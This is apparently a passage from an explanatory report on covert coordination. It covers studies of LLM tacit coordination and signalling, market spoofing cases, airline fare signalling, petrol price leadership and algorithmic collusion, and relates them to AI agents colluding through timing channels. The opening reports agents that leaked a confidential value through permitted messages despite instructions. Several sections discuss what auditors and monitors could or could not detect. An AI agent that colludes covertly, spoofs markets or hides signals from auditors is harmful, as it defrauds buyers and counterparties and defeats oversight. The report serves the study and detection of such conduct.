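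Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of newer frontier agents learned to convey a confidential value through permitted messages. To learn a code based on delays, agents would also have to adapt to each other's pace. People did this when playing The Mind, but most models did not.

### Choosing noon

Two strangers have to meet in a city tomorrow but cannot contact each other to agree on a time. If each picked one of the day's 1,440 minutes at random, they would almost certainly miss each other. Noon stands out, and each stranger can expect the other to think so too, even though it is no more convenient than 11:47. The economist Thomas Schelling called a choice like this a focal point.

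Strangers can coordinate on a focal point without sending each other a signal. Two agents that always act at noon coordinate perfectly, but neither learns anything about the other's private information from the timing. Petrol stations that raise their prices together may be using a fixed day of the week in the same way. Focal points can also give a signal its meaning. If A and B both assume that a keen supplier bids early, they share a code before their first contract.

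*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on problems of this kind. It used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score about 1. If seven of ten players choose the same one of four options and one player chooses each of the other three, the score is 1.9.

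The models in the main comparison agreed with each other more than people did when simply told to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose options in the middle, while people also used cultural cues. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people raised their performance to the human level or above.

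More reasoning did not reliably help models agree. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. That rule works only if both players see the list in the same order. Aharon and colleagues tested only how models choose an answer, so it is still unknown whether models would agree on a time as readily.

### A light that could mean cat or dog

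Signalling is harder for agents than making the same choice, because the receiver has to interpret what the sender did. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested signalling between agents that could not agree on anything beforehand. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which. The pair gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

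Alice can turn a light on or leave it off for free. She can also pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take half a point. If Bob interprets the light correctly with probability p, using it earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points. That is more than 5 only if p is above 75%. Two agents without an agreement have no good reason to be so confident, because "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes. Removing the wall is the better choice.

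Most models used the light anyway, and pairs of different models scored well below 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned it on for a cat. In one game its partner, GPT-5.2, took the light to mean a dog, and each model described its own code as the usual or natural one. Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so it conveyed no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose to remove the wall.

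Agents that wrote their whole strategy as computer code had similar trouble. Some listed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they matched "on" with "cat". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they matched "off" with "cat". Newer models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Agents can come to share a code without agreeing on one when the wording of a task makes one choice obvious. In another small game, code-writing agents independently matched the letter A with 1 and C with 2, and scored almost perfectly. "Early means keen" may be closer to this case than to the light, since eagerness is an ordinary reason for acting early. But Hayler and colleagues tested only which actions agents chose, not when they acted.

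The agents also received a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, and they then consistently removed the wall. But the same instruction hindered them in tasks where they needed to form a convention during play.

### Do copies of one model have an advantage?

Copies of a model have an advantage when they need to make the same choice. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated substantially better because their answers varied less. Gemini 3 Pro could also play the light game successfully with itself because its code was consistent.

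Most models were less consistent. If a model uses the code "on means cat" with probability q, whether it is sending or receiving, and the opposite code otherwise, two copies use the same code with probability q² + (1 − q)². When q is 70%, they match only 58% of the time. To reach the 75% that makes the light worthwhile, q has to be above about 85%. A model may also behave differently in the two roles. Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned the light on as Alice, but as Bob it interpreted "on" as cat and "off" as dog.

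Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model that consistently treated the same code as the natural one could have used this information to score 10 points every time, but performance got worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Now it did so in only about 5%, and in the rest it turned the light on regardless of the animal. The models apparently acted as if a copy would understand them, even though they had no consistent code.

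Being alike can even be a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. The two suppliers profit by going after different contracts, but copies with the same information would tend to pick the same one. The suppliers' different costs might lead the copies to choose different contracts without signalling, so a division of contracts between two copies is weak evidence of a covert channel.

### Noticing that there is a signal

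The models in the light game knew that Alice could use the light to signal, but Agent B would first have to realise that A's arrival times might mean something. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) studied this problem in people in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, using their "embodied communication game".

Two players at separate computers each move a figure around a box of four coloured squares. They see both figures move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. Their boxes always share at least one colour, and they score a point if they finish on the same colour. The players cannot speak or write, so they can signal only through the movements that take them to a square.

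Five of the 12 pairs failed to communicate, although they had about 40 minutes and a chance of a cash prize. Their longest runs of successive points were between 3 and 7, compared with between 14 and 83 for the seven successful pairs.

Five of the successful pairs built their code gradually. They first settled on a default colour, usually red, as a focal point and went to it whenever they could, which required no signal. Eventually, a player without a red square moved oddly, such as by going back and forth or circling the box, to mean "no red". The movement stood out because the partner expected a direct move to red. At first the partner knew only that red was unavailable, but after enough rounds the pair settled on a second colour, and the movement came to mean, say, blue. The pairs then easily developed codes for the other two colours. In the remaining two successful pairs, one player invented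 a whole code and kept using it until the other worked it out.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues then changed one rule so that a colour the players had just scored on was never available to both of them in the next round. A default colour alone could therefore not produce two points in a row. Any of the codes that earlier pairs had developed would still have worked, but only two of 12 new pairs managed to communicate.

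Across both versions, 17 pairs included a player who apparently tried to signal by repeating a movement. The partner understood in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the other 11. Players also used waiting, often stopping on a square to let their partner respond. But the signals for the other colours were movements, so the game did not test timing alone.

Arrival times would present the same difficulty. If A has always bid on different days, a Monday bid will not seem unusual to B. If A has bid on Thursdays for a year, a Monday bid will stand out to B, but also to an auditor who has A's past arrival times. Once B knows the code, A can signal without leaving its normal range of days. An auditor may therefore learn more from the agents' earliest dealings with each other than from their latest bids.

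## What do spoofing and quote stuffing show?

Spoofing and quote stuffing show that a sequence of orders can do harm even when every order in it is valid, and that timestamps in a log can help prove what a trader intended. They are weaker evidence about secret codes, because a spoofer deceives strangers and a quote stuffer gets in their way, and neither needs a partner who understands a signal.

### One spoof in the silver market

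An order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, each with a price and a quantity. In *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025), the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes the order book on CME Group's futures exchanges. Traders there are anonymous, can cancel an order at any time before it trades, and use the book to judge supply and demand. If buyers want far more than sellers are offering, the price will probably rise.

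Spoofing exploits this use of the book. The trader places orders he intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand and accept a different order he wants filled. *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2020), an order from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), records one such sequence to the millisecond. On 12 December 2011, a trader at the bank wanted to sell five silver contracts, or lots.

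| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:59:36.669 | The trader offers to sell 5 lots at $31.085 an ounce |
| 11:59:39.168 | He begins to enter five buy orders for a total of 50 lots, at $31.075 to $31.080 |
| 11:59:39.690 | After his fourth buy order, other traders begin to buy his 5 lots and soon take them all |
| 11:59:40.332 | He begins to cancel the buy orders |

The sell offer had been open for 2.5 seconds without filling completely. Buyers started to take it about half a second after the first buy order. The 50 lots of apparent demand just below $31.085 suggested that the price of silver was about to rise, which gave other traders a reason to buy immediately.

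All six orders were valid, and the exchange would have carried out any of them. Their combination looks odd because the trader wanted to sell five lots but bid for ten times as many, then cancelled those bids within about a second.

The trader sent the false message through the size and direction of the buy orders, which everyone could read, so this was not a timing channel by the definitions used here. Timing mattered because it let the trader withdraw the orders before anyone accepted them.

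### Michael Coscia's two order sizes

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, had a programmer automate this trick in both directions. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one cycle in copper futures, where the minimum price change was 5. Coscia's program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price, and then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Once the five contracts had sold, the program did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and placing orders to sell 184 contracts in total, first at 32770 and then at 32765. It bought its five contracts and immediately cancelled the large orders.

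The whole cycle took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on five contracts. Coscia's programs did this tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million, so the average cycle earned at most about $140. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

The spoofing charge depended on whether Coscia already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. He argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing distinguished his intent from theirs. The prosecution therefore compared his large orders with his small ones and with other firms' orders.

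| | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share that traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share that traded on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | 52% of his small orders |
| Share that stayed open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

Coscia's average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade, while for other traders the ratio was between 0.9 and 2.6. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use one order size and therefore have one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader the director's team had looked at in that period who had two cancellation rates.

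Besides the log, the jury had the programmer's testimony that Coscia had wanted something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as one of them began to trade, or when the small order had traded completely. The court contrasted this with legitimate orders that are also often cancelled, such as an order to trade immediately in full or not at all, because those are meant to trade if the conditions are right. It held that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing but that the jury could infer intent from all of it together.

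An AI agent that learned to spoof by trial and error might leave the same kind of log, but there might be no programmer who could explain the cancellation rules. Prosecutors would then have to rely much more on the statistics.

### Navinder Sarao's moving orders

Coscia's spoof orders stood out because they were open so briefly, but a spoofer can also leave orders open for a long time if he prices them where they are unlikely to trade. Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London, admitted to doing this in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016). One of his programs typically placed five sell orders at least two price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved all five orders by the same amount, usually in less than half a second. Other traders always saw a large supply near the market price, but the orders were rarely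 at risk of being filled.

Another program exploited the exchange's rule that orders at the same price trade first come, first served. When someone joined the queue behind Sarao's order, the program added one contract to it. The exchange treated the larger order as new and moved it to the back, so every other order at that price had to trade before his.

On 10 March 2014, Sarao placed five sell orders worth about $140 million in total at 9:34 a.m. and cancelled them all at about 11:00. A test for orders that last less than a second would have caught over 99% of Coscia's large orders but none of these five. To recognise Sarao's method, a monitor would have had to track the repeated changes to the prices of his orders and compare them with market movements.

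In 2014, Sarao told the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, but the log showed that he had switched on the program that placed them about 3,650 times and used it to place nearly 20,000 orders. He admitted to at least $12.9 million in unlawful gains across all his methods.

On 6 May 2010, Sarao used the program about 14 times, and while it was active its orders made up on average more than a fifth of the sell side of the order book. That day, in what is known as the "flash crash", the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered rapidly. According to Fortune (2016), US authorities argued that Sarao's tactics had played a major role in the crash. His guilty plea covers his trading that day, but in it he does not admit to causing the crash.

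### Floods of quotes

Quote stuffing is sending a flood of orders and cancelling most of them almost immediately. Exchanges, data vendors and rival traders' computers have to process every message, so the flood can delay the information that others trade on. The sender knows which messages are its own and can ignore them.

Spare capacity is only a partial remedy. According to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, a market's network includes data vendors, technology providers and investors that the securities regulator does not supervise. These participants have little reason to pay for equipment that can handle a once-a-decade surge in traffic.

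In *Quote Stuffing* (2016), Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness looked for short, intense spikes in quoting in US exchange-listed securities. More than 74% of the securities had at least one spike during 2010. The numbers of new and cancelled orders rose substantially during these spikes, while the orders became smaller and shorter-lived. Most of the spikes took place on the NYSE, Arca, Nasdaq and BATS exchanges.

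During periods of intense quoting, stocks were also less liquid, cost more to trade and had more volatile prices in the short term. However, important news or a faulty program could cause a spike in quoting too, and news can make prices volatile by itself. The results are therefore better evidence that floods of quotes and poor trading conditions occur together than that traders deliberately caused either.

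Lampson's program also burdened a shared machine, but to send a message to another program. A quote stuffer gains from the delay itself, even if nobody interprets it. Irregular delays would make it harder for other traders to signal through timing.

### Rules about intent and rules about effects

US law has banned spoofing by name since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Other provisions, which the CFTC also applied to JPMorgan, ban price manipulation and intentional or reckless schemes to deceive the market.

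A spoofer can commit fraud without making a false statement. Two precious-metals traders, James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, argued that wire fraud required one, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument in *United States of America v. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu*. In the *Smith* case, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that spoofing is deceptive because an order implies that its owner wants to trade, while the spoofer privately intends to cancel it. A court can therefore find deception in conduct even if every order states its price and quantity accurately.

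The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects. It covers orders, changes and cancellations that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also lists algorithmic strategies that disrupt or delay a trading system, or that make genuine orders harder to identify by overloading the order book. This fits quote stuffing more closely than the US definition of spoofing does. The EU rule may also be easier to apply to AI traders, because a regulator can assess misleading signals without first establishing intent.

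US spoofing cases over old trades continued into 2025. In August, the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions of Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak and Christopher Jordan, all formerly of JPMorgan. In December, a court ended the CFTC's civil case against Smith and Nowak with consent judgments. Smith's judgment requires him to pay $200,000 and permanently bars him from spoofing on a regulated exchange, according to the FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

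### Did the JPMorgan traders coordinate?

The JPMorgan case comes closest to coordination because many people in one firm used the same method. The CFTC found that traders on the precious-metals and Treasury desks had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders between 2008 and 2016. The bank gained $172 million and other market participants lost $312 million. In 2020 the bank admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay more than $920 million to settle claims about 15 traders (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020, *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case*).

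The traders communicated in ordinary ways. John Edmonds, who sat next to Smith and Nowak, testified that they had taught him to spoof. Another colleague, Christian Trunz, said he often pulled his chair up to Smith's screen to watch him trade, and that everyone on the desk could hear Smith's rapid mouse clicks (Fortune, 2022), which were a side channel.

The staff also wrote about the orders in electronic chats. In February 2009, about three minutes after one spoofing sequence, a trader told a salesperson in London that a colleague was "bidding up on the futures" in order to sell. The salesperson replied, "that worked!" Such messages explained a colleague's orders but contained no instructions about when to place the next one. In each of the CFTC's detailed examples, a single trader placed both the genuine order and the spoof orders, so he did not have to coordinate his timing with anyone.

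Prosecutors charged Smith, Nowak and Jordan with conspiracy. The jury acquitted Smith and Nowak of conspiracy, and prosecutors then dropped the charge against Jordan. Stellmach, Kumar and colleagues (2022) noted in *Two Former JPMorgan Precious Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme* that the jury also rejected the racketeering charges. The acquittals do not prove that the traders acted independently. But a former colleague had testified that Smith's trades were "carbon copies" of his own, and shared training could explain the similarity.

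Even the case against each trader individually was hard to prove from the log alone. In 100 sequences, 0.18% of the contracts in Smith's spoof orders traded, compared with 79% in his genuine orders. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22% and 90%. The two men barely disputed the pattern but said it was consistent with innocent trading. Colleagues testified about what the men had said, including Smith's explanation that "size moves the market". The jurors still reported a deadlock after a week, but they eventually convicted the men.

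JPMorgan's own surveillance system could not effectively identify spoofing until 2014. The bank then adopted a newer tool but still did not stop the practice, despite internal alerts, questions from the exchange and the regulator, and allegations by one of its traders.

### Deceiving a rival or informing a partner

Suppose the council's portal let suppliers withdraw their bids. Agent A could bid on Monday for a contract it did not want, wait for B to put its effort into other contracts, and withdraw on Thursday. This would be a form of spoofing. It would work without any agreement between A and B, like sensory manipulation in animals, because B already takes an early bid as a sign of interest.

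Unlike a spoofer's order, A's early bid in the original example is true, and B profits from understanding it. This affects who might report the scheme. A victim of spoofing loses money and may notice, and CME began to investigate Smith after a market participant complained. B has no reason to complain about a signal that helps it win other contracts at higher prices. The council loses money but does not know about the signal.

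Deception also limits itself. Spoofing works only while other traders believe that most orders are genuine, and the Coscia trial included evidence that some traders had left the market because of him. Two partners who benefit from an accurate signal don't face this limit and can use it indefinitely.

### AI traders that learn to hold back

Traders can also reach a collusive outcome without sending signals. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that learned to trade by trial and error. At the start of each period, every speculator knows what an asset will be worth at the end and decides how much to buy or sell. Other investors, called noise traders, place random orders. A market maker then sets the price, partly by inferring from the total orders what the speculators know.

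The speculators use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score, Q, for every action x in every situation s. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the speculator updates one score:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. The speculator usually takes the action with the highest score but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. It has no information about who else is trading or how the market works.

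A simplified example shows why collusion would pay. Two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than the market expects, and each unit that anyone buys raises the price by $1. If each buys 4 units, the price rises by $8, so each earns $4 per unit, or $16 in total. Neither could earn more by changing only its own order. If each buys only 3 units, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18. But a speculator that bought 4 while the other bought 3 would earn $20 and leave the other with $15, so each is tempted to cheat.

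Dou and colleagues found that the simulated speculators learned to hold back in a wide range of markets, by one of two mechanisms. One, which they call "artificial intelligence", works like a price trigger. Speculators trade cautiously until the price moves more than cautious trading would explain, then trade aggressively for a while. In the example, the price should rise by about $6 if both hold back, so a rise of $7 suggests that one of them bought an extra unit.

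The speculators learn this pattern without understanding it. At first, aggressive trading earns high scores because the others are still choosing at random. Once everyone trades aggressively, those scores fall. Through occasional experiments, the speculators then find that cautious trading pays better after moderate price movements, while aggressive trading still pays better after large ones. Cautious trading makes moderate movements more common, which reinforces the caution.

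A price trigger works only if prices reveal what the speculators did. If noise traders often buy or sell several units at random, a $7 rise reveals very little about the speculators' trades. The mechanism also needs many investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. When there are few such investors, the market maker concentrates on inferring what the speculators know. To protect their information, the speculators then have to trade so cautiously that prices no longer reveal who has cheated.

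The other mechanism, "artificial stupidity", is a learning bias that gets stronger with more noise. Suppose noise traders happen to buy 10 units alongside the two speculators. If the speculators bought 4 units each, the price rises by $18 and each loses $24. If they bought 3 each, it rises by $16 and each loses $12. After a large loss, a speculator gives aggressive trading a very low score and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low. Lucky trades don't cause the opposite error, because the speculator repeats them until the score falls to a realistic level. The speculators all end up too cautious, and each profits from the others' caution.

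The two mechanisms respond differently when the market changes.

| Change | Price trigger | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer speculators | More collusion | More collusion |
| Less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More weight on future profit | More collusion | Little effect |

With either mechanism, more collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. The price trigger became stronger when Dou and colleagues gave the speculators more information about the past, such as earlier order flows or a longer price history.

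Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say that their traders had no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results, as speculators earning more than they would under competition, although each could gain in the short run by trading more aggressively at the others' expense. They accept that the learning bias might not count as collusion under a stricter definition from research on retail pricing. The harm to other investors is similar whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

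The two kinds of trader differ in what they need to observe, which is the more useful difference for a regulator. A price trigger depends on the last price, so hiding that price from the speculators should stop it from working. Traders with the learning bias should stay cautious, because their caution does not depend on watching anyone. Neither mechanism involves timing, since all the speculators trade once per period and choose only how much to buy or sell.

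## Do sellers coordinate through when they change prices?

Some sellers do. In Perth, Australia, one company led petrol stations to raise their prices together every Thursday, largely by choosing when to raise its own. Other sellers have reached higher prices by writing dates into their fares, resetting prices overnight or changing prices faster than a rival. Some of these methods work even if nobody interprets a signal.

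### Fares that nobody could buy yet

In December 1992, the US government sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), a fare database that the airlines owned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) describes how the airlines allegedly used ATP to negotiate. The airlines sent ATP their fare changes every weekday, and ATP passed them on to all the airlines and to travel agents' booking systems. A fare could have a first ticket date, when it was due to go on sale, and a last ticket date, when it was due to end, but neither date was binding.

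An airline that wanted to raise a fare would file the higher fare with a first ticket date about two weeks away, and put a last ticket date on the existing one. Rivals could agree by filing the same fare with the same date, or make a counterproposal by filing a different fare or adding other routes. If an important competitor had not agreed as the date approached, the airlines postponed the date. Meanwhile they kept selling tickets at the old fare, so they lost no passengers if a proposal failed.

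The airlines used last ticket dates to get rid of discounts. Suppose airline A offered a discount on a route that mattered to airline B. B would file a similar discount on one of A's profitable routes, with a last ticket date only a few days away. This signaled that B would end its discount if A did the same, and A could accept by putting a matching date on its own discount. Footnote codes linked the related fares. Travel agents could not see these codes and could look at only one route at a time, while the airlines had software that sorted all the changes into daily reports.

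The dates were part of the filings, so a monitor with access to the content of all the filings could have read them. This was a covert channel but not a timing channel, because the message did not depend on when an airline filed.

Higher fuel prices or a busy holiday season could explain why all the airlines would raise fares at once, but not why they would repeatedly postpone fares that nobody could buy, or use codes to link a discount on one route to a discount on another. An airline that was only imitating its rivals could have waited for their higher fares to go on sale. These remain allegations because the airlines settled before trial.

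The settlement banned first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates only on new promotional fares, generally ones the airline had advertised to the public. It also banned codes that linked fares, and fares that no sensible customer would buy because the same ticket was available for less. The airlines could still set their own prices, even in response to each other. The judgment against United and USAir became final in November 1993, and the other six airlines and ATP agreed to a similar one in 1994. According to the Federal Register (1994), the 1994 judgment's restrictions on the six airlines were to last ten years.

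After the settlement, an airline that wanted to propose a higher fare had to put it on sale and risk losing customers. It could reduce that risk by withdrawing the fare quickly. Justice Department lawyers raised concerns about this practice, which they called "flashing", at the trial over JetBlue's planned purchase of Spirit, Air Freight News reported. A quick withdrawal could be part of such a proposal, but an airline might also withdraw a fare quickly because it had made a mistake.

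### How Perth's petrol stations settled on Thursday

*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) analysed 1.6 million daily prices from 687 petrol stations in Perth between 2001 and the start of 2015. Prices moved in cycles, jumping by about 11 cents a litre on average and then falling a little each day until the next jump. Before April 2009, the jumps came on various days of the week, and the average cycle length varied between one and five weeks.

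A state scheme called Fuelwatch made every price public. Each station had to submit its price for the next day by 2 p.m. and charge it for 24 hours from 6 a.m. Fuelwatch published the new prices at 2:30 p.m., so no station could see a rival's price for a given day before submitting its own. But BP's prices for Wednesday were public on Tuesday afternoon, almost a day before rivals had to submit theirs for Thursday.

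BP was the largest retailer, with about 22% of the stations. Its main rivals were Caltex and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths.

| Period | When BP raised prices | When its rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2009 | Wednesday | Thursday |
| August to November 2009 | Wednesday | Friday, after Caltex switched |
| December 2009 to February 2010 | Friday at first, then unstable | Friday at first, then unstable |
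| One week in March 2010 | Thursday | Mostly not on Thursday until the following week |
| March 2010 to August 2012 | Wednesday at a shrinking group of stations, Thursday at the rest | Thursday |
| After August 2012 | Thursday | Thursday |

Raising prices first was expensive for BP, unlike the airlines' proposals. For two days a week, its prices were 10% to 15% higher than its rivals', which waited until Friday to raise theirs.

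The turning point came in one week of March 2010, when BP skipped its usual Wednesday price rise and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths raised theirs on Thursday, while some BP stations went back to raising prices first, on Wednesday.

About ten weeks later, BP skipped Wednesday again. This time Caltex joined it on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, which showed that they still needed a lead. BP resumed its Wednesday rises the following week. The next two times BP skipped Wednesday, Coles and Woolworths raised prices on Thursday without a lead. After three more skips, Thursday had become a focal point and BP stopped leading altogether.

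The Wednesday rises at the leading BP stations showed rivals how high to raise their prices, as well as when. In at least 90% of weeks, each rival's typical Thursday price exactly matched the leading stations' price from the day before. The sellers also adopted a convention of cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day, so prices fell 12 cents over the six daily cuts between one Thursday and the next. A higher Thursday price therefore meant higher prices all week. Between March 2010 and July 2012, BP increased the margin at its leading stations from 14.2 to 17 cents.

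Perth's average margin rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were also rising elsewhere in Australia. Perth's rose by 1 to 3.5 cents more than those in other cities, depending on the period and sample, so coordination probably accounts for only part of the increase.

Shared costs do not explain the Thursday pattern. Before 2010, prices jumped when they had fallen close to wholesale cost, but afterwards they jumped every week, even when they were still well above it. Wholesale costs also did not predict the weeks when BP experimented. Byrne and de Roos found no major change in demand or policy that would explain why sellers chose Thursday only from 2009, though demand might make it a good day for a rise.

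Independent imitation is a better explanation, at least for the early period. A rival that saw BP's Wednesday price could follow on Thursday because it was profitable, without any agreement. But imitation cannot explain how the sellers all raised prices on the same Thursday when BP had not gone first, since none of them could see the others' prices in advance. A shared expectation can explain this. Phone calls could too, and Byrne and de Roos could not rule them out, although the rivals' gradual and uneven adjustment suggests that they learned from prices.

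In Melbourne, petrol retailers shared price data through a platform. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that they coordinated without speaking to each other, whereas Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s had needed 40 to 45 phone calls. The smaller retailer could raise its prices after the dominant one and win customers with its lower price in the meantime, so the length of the delay affected how the two shared the profit. When the delay grew too long, the dominant retailer abandoned the price cycle.

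### Prices that go up at four in the morning

On Amazon, several sellers often offer the same product, and most buyers take the offer that Amazon displays most prominently, which is usually the cheapest. Many sellers use software that undercuts the cheapest rival by a small amount. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2024) found that sellers who started using such tools lowered their prices by 16.9% and market prices fell by 9.7%.

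If every seller did this, prices would keep falling, so software companies developed "resetting" strategies. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other a cent at a time from $20 to $16. One seller's program then resets its price to $20. The other seller's program always charges a cent less than its rival, so it raises its price to $19.99 and the undercutting begins again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that adopting a resetting strategy eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. Such cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

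When a cycle lasted about a day, the reset almost always came between 1 a.m. and 9 a.m. Chicago time, usually around 4 a.m. Few people shop at that hour, so a seller loses few sales by being more expensive than its rivals for a while.

Predictable demand is enough to explain this timing. Every seller has its own reason to choose the quietest hour, so frequent resets at 4 a.m. are weak evidence of coordination. An earlier version of Musolff's study tested a separate question, whether resets cause rivals to raise their prices, by comparing days when scheduled resets went ahead with days when the repricing company's overloaded system failed to carry them out. Competitors' prices were 1.2% higher when the resets went ahead. The overload came mainly from activity on other products, so changes in a product's own cost or demand are unlikely to explain the difference.

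The resets work because the second program sets its price one cent below its rival's and therefore follows it up as well as down. It would do the same at any hour, so the hour of a reset is not a signal to it. The seller that resets is exploiting an existing response, as animal signallers do when they use sensory manipulation, and the two programs do not need a shared code.

### Raising prices by being faster

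*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) uses hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers, collected over about 18 months. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily retailer charged about 10% more for identical products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

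A simple example shows how unequal speed can raise prices. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells

12 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (its rival's price)

units a week. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges $3 and earns $27, and neither could earn more by changing only its own price. Now suppose that one has to set its price on Sunday for the whole week, while the other can respond at once. If the slow seller charges p dollars, the fast seller's most profitable price is 2 + p/3. The slow seller knows that any cut will provoke another, so cutting is less attractive. It charges $3.43, the fast seller charges $3.14, and both earn more than before.

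Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, added commitment, meaning that the fast seller chooses a pricing rule and rarely changes it. In the example, let its program charge $6, the price that would give the two sellers the highest total profit. If the slow seller charges less, the program switches to its most profitable response for the rest of the week. Write α for the share of the week that remains when it reacts. By undercutting at price p, the slow seller would earn

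(1 − α) × p(24 − 3p) + α × p(16 − 7p/3).

If the program could not react until the next week, α would be 0, and the slow seller would cut its price to $4 and earn $48, compared with $36 for staying at $6. If the program reacts after a quarter of the week, α is 0.75. The slow seller's best price cut, to $3.60, would earn $32.40, so it stays at $6. In this example, a reaction within about three days is fast enough to keep the slow seller at $6.

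| Situation | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | $3.00 | $3.00 | $27.00 | $27.00 |
| Fast seller responds at once | $3.43 | $3.14 | $27.43 | $29.63 |
| Fast seller also commits to punishing cuts | $6.00 | $6.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |

The fast seller could earn $48 in the short run by undercutting the $6 price, but its commitment to the rule prevents this. The slow seller doesn't need to want to cooperate, because staying at $6 earns it the most in the current week. Brown and MacKay showed that the fast seller can earn more than its share of the profits from collusion, and that consumers can be worse off than if the sellers had colluded.

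The retail data support part of this account. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its price for the same product 13% more often than usual, and the second fastest 34% more often. If a common cost or demand shock had caused the changes, the fast retailers would probably have moved first, but they did not change prices more often than usual beforehand. The price gaps are weaker evidence, since retailers also differ in their customers and services. Brown and MacKay (2019) estimated, using a simulation based on their data, that unequal technology raised average prices by 5%.

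A natural experiment provides more direct evidence. The settlement of an antitrust case over petrol prices cut off one retailer's access to fast, detailed data on its rivals. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that price competition then weakened. Because that retailer could no longer react quickly, it was in effect committed to its prices.

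### Moving together or taking turns

Unlike real markets, simulations can hold costs and demand constant. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Dou and colleagues later gave their simulated traders. In each round, all the sellers chose their prices at the same time. They consistently learned to charge more than they would under competition, without communicating. If one undercut the others, prices fell for a period as punishment and then gradually recovered. The result also held with more sellers, unequal costs or demand, and several kinds of uncertainty.

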